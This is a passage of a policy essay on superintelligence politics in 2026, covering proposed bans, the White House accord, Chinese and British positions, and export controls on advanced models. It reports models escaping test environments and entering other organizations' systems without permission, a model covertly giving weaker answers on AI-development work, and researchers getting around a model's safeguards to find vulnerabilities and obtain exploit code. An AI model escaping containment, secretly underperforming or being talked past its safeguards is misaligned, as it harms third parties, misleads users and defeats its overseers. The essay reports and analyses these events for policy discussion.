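Sanders answers with the example of Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Browne argues that a ban is in every government's interest because no state would benefit from a technology that nobody can control. This is a good argument if superintelligence is uncontrollable, but a government that expects to control it, or suspects that its rivals expect to, has a reason to keep building. Reagan and Gorbachev also negotiated over missiles that inspectors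 could count, and improvements in software are harder to count. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for a more limited agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Opponents can also argue that a ban would be unenforceable because nobody can identify superintelligence until it exists. The sponsors try to solve this by restricting earlier steps, but the law then covers a lot of ordinary work. A model that gets better at finding mistakes in software usually gets better at hacking too, so a company improving a programming assistant could break the British law. The draft would require ministers to set precautions in proportion to the risk and to review the reasoning behind them at least every six months. They would need officials who understand the newest systems about as well as the developers do. The register of computing customers is the most practical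 part of the draft, because large data centers are much easier to inspect than a model's skills, but it would not stop a British company from moving its research abroad.

A third objection is that existing law is enough. Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, found that English courts can already hold businesses liable for harm their AI causes, even if it is unintended. Employers, careless professionals and makers of defective products could all have to pay. The government told the Lords in February that it would legislate "where necessary" without stifling innovation, according to Westminster Brief (2026). Relying on existing law is reasonable for bad medical advice or a faulty product, but the case is much weaker for superintelligence, because a company cannot pay compensation for a disaster that destroys the company, the courts or the victims'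 heirs. Browne adds that the AI Security Institute can test models only if companies agree.

Some people who take the danger seriously prefer a milder response. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting superintelligence but wanted "a more measured approach". *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative site Townhall, favored regulation and better security over a ban. Others think talk of an apocalypse is advertising for AI companies, as Walker notes, and would rather deal with the harm AI does now.

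### Parties, money and the midterms

The ban has become a cause of the Democratic Party's left wing. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and that progressives in Congress want potential presidential candidates to make the ban a priority. Other Democrats have been more cautious. In September, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. In the House, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act with voluntary guidelines. Common Dreams contrasted their proposal with the Sanders bill.

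The question of whether to build superintelligence has so far divided people within the parties rather than defining the parties, as Hugo de Garis expected it to. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September with Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and both men oppose new data centers. But both sponsors of the American ban are on the left, and critics of AI in the two parties agree that it is dangerous but do not yet support the same ban. The signatories of the British letter were more varied and included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians.

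AI companies and their investors have put far more money into American elections than they used to. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favor light regulation and a single set of national rules over separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic, which is itself building very advanced AI, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These figures are early commitments, not campaign totals. The two groups disagree about how to regulate the industry, and neither was founded to ban superintelligence.

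The midterm elections on 3 November were a poor test of support for a ban. Sanders and Casar had unveiled their bill only six weeks earlier, and few voters treated AI as a leading issue. A candidate backed by an AI group could have won because of the group's money, a weak opponent or a safe district. The group's advertisements may not even have mentioned AI, just as the cryptocurrency industry's political groups mostly ran advertisements about other subjects in 2024.

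Better evidence would come from comparing similar districts where one candidate campaigned on a ban and another did not, or from asking voters what changed their minds. Even if the midterms change who controls Congress, any ban passed before January 2029 will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

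## Heads of government in the United States, China and Britain

Presidents and prime ministers can do more about superintelligence than the legislators who want to ban it. They direct intelligence agencies, negotiate with foreign rivals and can summon the heads of AI companies. In the autumn of 2026, Xi Jinping of China and Andy Burnham of Britain both called for AI to stay under human control, while Donald Trump told Americans that there was a conspiracy against it. The three leaders sounded very different, but their main announcements about AI's dangers and who should govern it had little legal force:

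| Announcement | Date in 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue channel | 25 September | The two governments discuss AI's risks and benefits |
| US order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" | 29 September | Federal agencies change their wording, and the president's science adviser proposes a definition |
| White House accord with AI companies | 29 September | Nothing that a court can enforce |
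| US "Super Intelligence Force" | Early October | Nothing by itself, since it has no statutory authority |
| Chinese plan to speed up AI legislation | 3 November | Nothing until the laws and standards appear |
| British Cabinet committee on AI | 30 November | Ministers discuss AI policy, with Burnham in the chair |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November | Nothing unless other governments agree to it |

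### Trump's answer to the warnings

The alarm in September began inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction in the not-too-distant future, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). A senior safety researcher still at the company estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed slowing development to allow more time for managing the risks. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the proposal.

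Nick Bostrom expected states to step in once respected experts said that superintelligence was close. Donald Trump took the warnings as an attack on the industry. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

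Trump claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He was probably thinking of June, when officials made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks.

Trump mainly describes AI as a source of national power. He wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and has often repeated the point. He never describes AI as a threat to the state's authority. He may see no danger to his own position, in which case he would have no reason to block the technology under Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Or he may regard the companies as possible rivals and want to assert his authority over them. The remark about Amodei fits the second explanation slightly better, but annoyance with a critic could also explain it.

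Trump's term limit may also matter. The ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model blocks a technology to protect power that he could otherwise hold for many more periods. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so he is due to leave office in January 2029 whatever AI does to American politics. A technology that could make a first-term president lose the next election is much less of a threat to him, unless it destabilizes the government before he leaves.

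The president's judgment alone is a weak safeguard, because courts and Congress have nothing to enforce and companies cannot know in advance what the president will object to. It also gives no protection against a president who misuses the strongest AI systems, which 80,000 Hours thinks is one way a small group could take control of a country.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after that post, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

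1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes the risk that they help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.
2. A team inside the company checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

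The first layer also covers models that break into computer systems when nobody intended them to. Mascellino connects this to recent incidents at three of the companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, Astra 6.1, because it had not met safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

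These incidents seem to have influenced the accord, which gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that warning shots make governments act. But he expected them to lead to a government project, whereas the accord left the companies in charge of their own safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to police themselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) includes a description of the accord as "almost like a constitution", though courts can't enforce it as they can a constitution.

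The executives were more reserved. Musk compared the arrangement to "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than each company grading only its own. Amodei agreed with Trump that winning was important, but said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

Banks organize their internal controls in much the same way, but government examiners also inspect banks and can punish them. None of the accord's four layers gives Congress or a government agency a role. Voters would probably prefer an accord that did, since most of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted the government to lead on safety standards. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Matt O'Shaughnessy feared that AI rules would suit large companies better than small ones. This is more likely when the large companies write the rules.

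The accord's signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and outside auditors could collect information legislators would need. For now, a company that abandons the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

Trump also tried to reassure voters about data centers, whose effects on electricity bills, water and land had become an issue in the midterm campaigns. He promised that AI companies would help host communities with schools and teachers. Such help can compensate a town for higher electricity bills, but it does not address fears of losing control of AI.

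### A new name without a new definition

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order that made "Super Intelligence" the official name for AI. Its stated purpose is to reflect what the technologies can do and "the limitless opportunities they create for the American people". In a passage that Giella quotes, the order credits today's strongest systems with amplifying human ingenuity in science, medicine and nearly every other field. This language presents AI as a source of national achievement and describes what it will do for people, without suggesting that it might replace them. Three months earlier, Trump had still used the name "artificial intelligence" in The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

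The legal definition of "Super Intelligence" comes from an existing statute. It covers any machine-based system, regardless of capability, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans, if those outputs influence real or virtual environments. Both a spam filter and OpenAI's strongest model therefore qualify.

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and any changes to the statutes that mention AI. The deadline was 28 November. A day later, *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, reported Trump's statement about the name but gave no new definition. On 6 December Giella was still using the existing statutory definition. Kratsios may have sent the president a draft without publishing it, but only Congress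 can change the statute.

Trump cannot make everyone use the name "Super Intelligence", though he has called people who refuse "THE ENEMY!" He can tell federal agencies which words to use, but the First Amendment protects other people's choice of words, and states control their own documents. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Existing contracts, grants and regulations that use "AI" also stay as they are, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*.

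In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that the change of name matters because it brings Trump into the debate over whether AI will lead to utopia or disaster. The order's language does put him on the optimists' side. But Trump gave reporters a simpler explanation, saying he prefers the new name because "it's not artificial".

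If officials call every AI system "Super Intelligence", superintelligence itself could become harder to discuss. A bill to ban it would sound like a ban on all AI, including spam filters. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, says Congress will not use "SI" unless it means a model that has reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". Superintelligence would then remain distinct from other AI in law, even if the executive branch used one name for both.

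In early October Trump also named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot make binding rules of its own, although its members keep the powers of their own offices. Giella attributes recent guidance on AI compliance to a "Super Intelligence Task Force", also led by Clayton.

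Trump's choice of an intelligence chief to lead the group suggests that he sees AI partly as a national security issue. This fits Bostrom's expectation that intelligence agencies would take an interest, and O'Shaughnessy's that security officials would gain influence over AI policy. However, Trump may have been concerned about foreign spies and hackers, so the appointment does not show that he fears the American companies.

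On 4 December Trump came closer to admitting a danger. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said, adding that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He said this as an aside while praising the new name, and immediately returned to the praise. The tone differs from September's talk of a conspiracy, but the remark is poor evidence that his policy has changed.

### China and human control

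Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about limits on AI. At their summit in Washington on 24 September, he said the two countries could and should ensure that AI's development was "always under human control" and served people's well-being. He raised human control again when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November.

When Xi speaks of "human control", he could be thinking of the public, the Communist Party or both, because an AI system that no human controls is also one that the Party does not control. Chinese regulation gives a better idea of what the government protects. The 2023 draft rules that Samuel Hammond cites include a ban on subversive content, which a government that feared only accidents would not have needed.

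In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), said that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

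The Party controls what *Qiushi* prints, so the editors must at least have considered the warning acceptable. Its publication weakens the view, reported in some form by both Delaney and Mazarr, that influential people in China do not take rapid progress to superintelligence seriously. The journal would be unlikely to publish an essay about human extinction if all its readers dismissed the idea as fanciful and foreign.

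It is much less certain that the essay announces a policy. Sheehan compares it with earlier Chinese language about AI, and strong language need not lead to strong rules. The essay is about global governance, so it may be partly intended for foreign governments. China also has something to gain from international cooperation. It objects to American export controls on semiconductors, and its developers are some months behind the leading American companies, so shared limits on the most advanced systems would restrict American developers more than Chinese ones.

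On 3 November, the Chinese government's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover anything from chatbots that produce politically forbidden content to models that improve themselves. A rule limiting the training of the strongest systems by state laboratories and the armed forces, as well as private companies, would be clearer evidence that the government fears an intelligence explosion.

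China wants AI for the same reasons as the United States. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition". She thinks this makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together. Xi's position is therefore compatible with building superintelligence as fast as possible, if he believes China can control it.

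### What the Trump–Xi meetings produced

The September summit was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails, an interpretation that fits everything else he said that month, though out of context the post could be read as a call to freeze the technology.

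The White House gave a more cooperative account the next day, announcing a channel for dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up exchange in November. It also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *Qiushi* still used the term "AI" in November, at least in English translation, though a Party journal is not obliged to follow a diplomatic agreement on terminology.

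These accounts of the summit conflict less than they seem to. Trump could agree to talk about risks and still refuse to limit American companies, because talking commits him to nothing. The day before the summit, Kratsios had told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, but a channel between two governments does not create such a structure. The channel may not have been a new idea, since The New Daily notes that Reuters had earlier reported plans for lower-level officials from both countries to discuss AI risks in mid-September.

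The leaders' positions were no closer in November, and the September agreement had not persuaded Trump to accept international rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that at talks in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. It is unclear whether these talks were the follow-up exchange the White House had promised or a separate event.

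A dialogue channel could still be useful in an emergency. The players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises had to rule out China as the attacker before they could ask for its help, and officials who already knew their counterparts could do that faster. Shortly before the summit, OpenAI called for a similar arrangement, with secure channels through which governments and critical infrastructure operators could share warnings.

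The channel does much less to slow a race. For that, the two governments would need to agree on what each may build and how the other could check, which is closer to the inspections Ro Khanna wants. Rivalry also worries people who favor slowing down. When Amodei announced his own company's slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a foreign threat of this kind can make even a worried ruler go ahead.

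### Britain's principles before a law

Burnham described the danger to the public more specifically than Trump or Xi did. In a speech on 30 November, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control.

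Burnham wants to put this into an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. Britain will seek support for it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

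Burnham did not announce a law. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His government also opposes Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, even though it would forbid companies to automate AI research, which Burnham had warned about. He and Sobel agree about much of the danger but disagree about what Britain should do by itself.

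There is a reasonable case for Burnham's order of events. American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest AI systems, and a British law would not stop them from building superintelligence abroad. If the United States and China accepted common principles, Britain could write a law that matched them without driving its own developers away.

But the plan depends on governments that have shown little interest in it. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could prevent an agreement or weaken it until it required nothing. American officials had rejected new international structures in September, and Trump had argued against regulation in Shenzhen less than two weeks before Burnham spoke. Trump might accept a voluntary version, because the compact covers some of the same subjects as the White House accord, including independent checks. Companies would then have made similar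 promises under both agreements, and neither would be legally binding.

Negotiations that depend on a G20 presidency in 2027 could also finish too late if AI soon starts to improve itself without human direction. Parliament could achieve some of the compact's aims without foreign help or waiting for the G20. It could let the AI Security Institute test any model sold in Britain, with or without the company's consent, and require companies to report serious incidents.

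This delay is some evidence that Burnham does not fear for his government's own power. If he thought AI companies might soon overpower the British state, he would have a strong reason to get legal control over them quickly, and a British government can usually pass the laws it wants. The delay could also mean that he expects the threat to come from systems built abroad, which a domestic law could do little about. In public, he bases his argument on the danger to humanity in general, and he has not yet said what Britain will do if other countries refuse the compact.

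## Restrictions on access to the strongest AI systems

American officials have done more to control AI than Trump's speeches suggest. In June 2026 they made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide, and two weeks later they approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model. Critics on the left and the right call this de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls which AI models companies may release even though there is no licensing law. The rules are still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, pointed out that it was unclear which models the rules covered, who had seen the rules, and whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

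None of these models is superintelligent, but a government could restrict superintelligence in the same ways. The table lists the main restrictions of 2026, including one that a company adopted voluntarily.

| Date | Who lost or never got access | Who had access | Authority | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The public (Mythos) | A handful of organizations | Anthropic's own decision | No existing safeguards were good enough |
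| 12 June | All foreign nationals, and in practice every customer (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | Anthropic's staff, except foreign nationals | Export controls | Someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 26 June | Everyone not on an approved list (Mythos 5) | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies | The same export controls, partly lifted | Anthropic had addressed the risks |
| 26 June | The public (GPT-5.6) | About 20 companies | A White House request | Officials were still working out how to test new models |
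| 19 November | Chinese companies that rent large amounts of computing power, unless the supplier has a license | Other customers | Export controls | Chinese companies were using chips they could not import |
| November, reportedly | Most cryptography researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic | A small team working with the National Security Agency (NSA) | A request | AI might soon break current encryption |

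### Limits that companies set themselves

Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company thought no existing safeguards would make it safe for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public version less than three months later.

In June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests about hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic kept this division when it upgraded both models in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI similarly held back Astra 6.1 that month.

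One of Fable 5's limits was hidden from users. The model gave deliberately weaker answers when it detected advanced AI development, such as work on systems for training large models (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it did not want to speed up the developers most willing to break its terms. After a day of complaints, Anthropic apologized and promised to tell users when the limit applied, but did not promise to remove it.

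### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

The White House published Trump's order on advanced AI on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and one clause rules out using the order to create a compulsory license or permit. Just Security, a legal site, argued that Trump could not lawfully impose such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would stop him if he tried.

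Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used an export statute to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

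The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

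Anthropic disputed that the report showed any special danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the models, so others could check the results. The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

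The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department used a type of letter that confidentially tells one company it now needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the ban covered foreigners from every country.

A bigger problem is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under Commerce's rules, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country, but only if it releases the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

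Commerce's best argument is that access can leak the technology. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But Commerce does not count giving a foreigner finished software as this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, one company sued over the ban. The controls ended a week later, so the court had little time to decide whether they were legal.

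Anthropic's models came back online in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 for an approved list of users. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*).

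Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power. After the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the government on which foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

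### A request that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time a US administration had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might need to release the model in stages but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

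OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the normal process, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

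The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export controls an "implicit threat" to every developer. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, predicted that the voluntary system would become involuntary in practice. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that he considered this confirmed by 26 June.

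### The secret framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, only participating companies could see the details, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that companies submit closed models for review and that the framework does not restrict open models already released.

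Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, asked for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies. It sued four federal offices on 1 September to get an answer (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release these details in early November.

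### Chips and codes

The November chip rule targets foreign competitors. Earlier export controls stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips, but the companies could still use those chips over the internet in data centers outside China. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if the Chinese developer Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between its major models to double to at least a year.

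In the most recent case, the *New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request came weeks earlier, before rumors spread that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, remained unbroken.

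In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said they had told the government about weaknesses in encryption but saw no immediate threat to the public.

The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency denied slowing AI. If the NSA did make the request, the companies appear to have followed only part of it.

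### The case for restriction

A model that finds weaknesses in software can help both attackers and defenders, but if defenders get it first, they can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic gave this reason for its program of vetted partners, and it is convincing when the restriction is short and the right defenders have access. A list of large companies would leave out many of the easiest targets. The June order tries to address this by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate.

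A head start is less useful against biological weapons. Programmers can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but people would need a new vaccine or drug, which takes far longer to develop and distribute. The threat of biological weapons is therefore an argument for longer restrictions, though on fewer abilities. Fable 5's filters, for example, block dangerous questions about biology without keeping the whole model from the public.

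Restricting access can also make models harder to steal. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of distilling its models, which means training their own models on the outputs. Distillation is harder when only a few vetted customers can query a model. Keeping fewer copies of the weights in fewer places would also help, because anyone who stole the weights would have the entire model.

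All three arguments are weaker if similar systems are available elsewhere. Anthropic says the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could produce the exploit that led to Fable 5's withdrawal, and the US government cannot withdraw Kimi K2.7. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned in June that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese developers sell theirs. A lead of a few months still gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, but it would not justify restrictions that last for years.

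### The case against restriction

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research group fast.ai, made the main objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI would probably fail to keep people safe and would concentrate power in the few organizations that still had the strongest models. Everyone else, he argued, would lose the means to defend themselves, including against those organizations. Howard wanted openness and broad consultation instead.

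Fable 5's hidden limit gave him a clear example, because Anthropic could use its best model for advanced AI research while weakening it for outsiders doing the same work. In his view, the "power imbalance increases" as a result. Ball wrote that this "secret sabotage" made it more believable that AI companies exaggerate danger to protect monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead a project at Anthropic to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such abilities slows research on diseases such as cancer.

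Government control has a similar problem. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives the example of an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the selection criteria and the lists of approved partners are secret. The conservative James Madison Institute similarly objects that a company cannot earn money from a model until officials allow its release, so an administration could demand concessions, including limits on what the model may say.

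Restriction can also fail because other people make the same discovery, as they did with public-key cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research.

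These objections are weaker against a two-week delay than against a permanent one, because no party or company could gain much control over a country in two weeks with a slightly better model. But the stronger AI becomes, the more damage a criminal could do with it, and the more power a group would gain from having it alone. The dispute is therefore likely to become more serious as AI approaches superintelligence, and secret restrictions by a few officials or executives would become much more dangerous.

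### Access for courts, legislators and auditors

80,000 Hours favors a middle course that would keep a dangerous system from the public but give bodies such as Congress and independent auditors enough access to check the people who control it. Others have suggested ways for outsiders to check the government's decisions.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power by law and to ensure that the government discloses each use, courts can review it, and Congress can overturn it. Two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts to write such rules. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle,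 2026) argues that any licensing system should include protections for free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

Settling some disputes would require access to the models as well as information about decisions. In June the government believed that Fable 5 was dangerous, and Anthropic said weaker models could do the same things. A judge with a technical expert and access to the models could have tested Anthropic's claim directly. Members of both parties in Congress could also use a restricted system to study bills and question the administration's claims, which would make it harder for a president to gain a private advantage from the system.

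More users would create more chances for theft. Congress would need staff who understand the systems, and courts would need an emergency procedure, because most lawsuits take months and the June controls lasted 18 days. Auditors would have to report to Congress or the courts as well as to a company's board, and the White House accord does not require this.

These difficulties seem manageable because American courts and congressional committees already handle military and intelligence secrets. The harder political problem is getting such a law past the veto of a president whose power it would limit.

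### What different motives would predict

Officials rarely admit to selfish reasons, but different motives should lead to different behavior.

| Main motive | What officials should do |
|---|---|
| Protecting their own position | Keep for themselves the systems they deny to others, choose loyal partners, restrict tools for persuasion and organizing, and keep the limits in place |
| Protecting the public | Treat equally dangerous models alike, restrict Americans as well as foreigners, and lift the limits once the danger has passed |
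| Staying ahead of rivals | Restrict foreigners and chips while helping American companies release models quickly |
| Disciplining a company | Treat a company they dislike more harshly than its competitors, and relent when it makes concessions |

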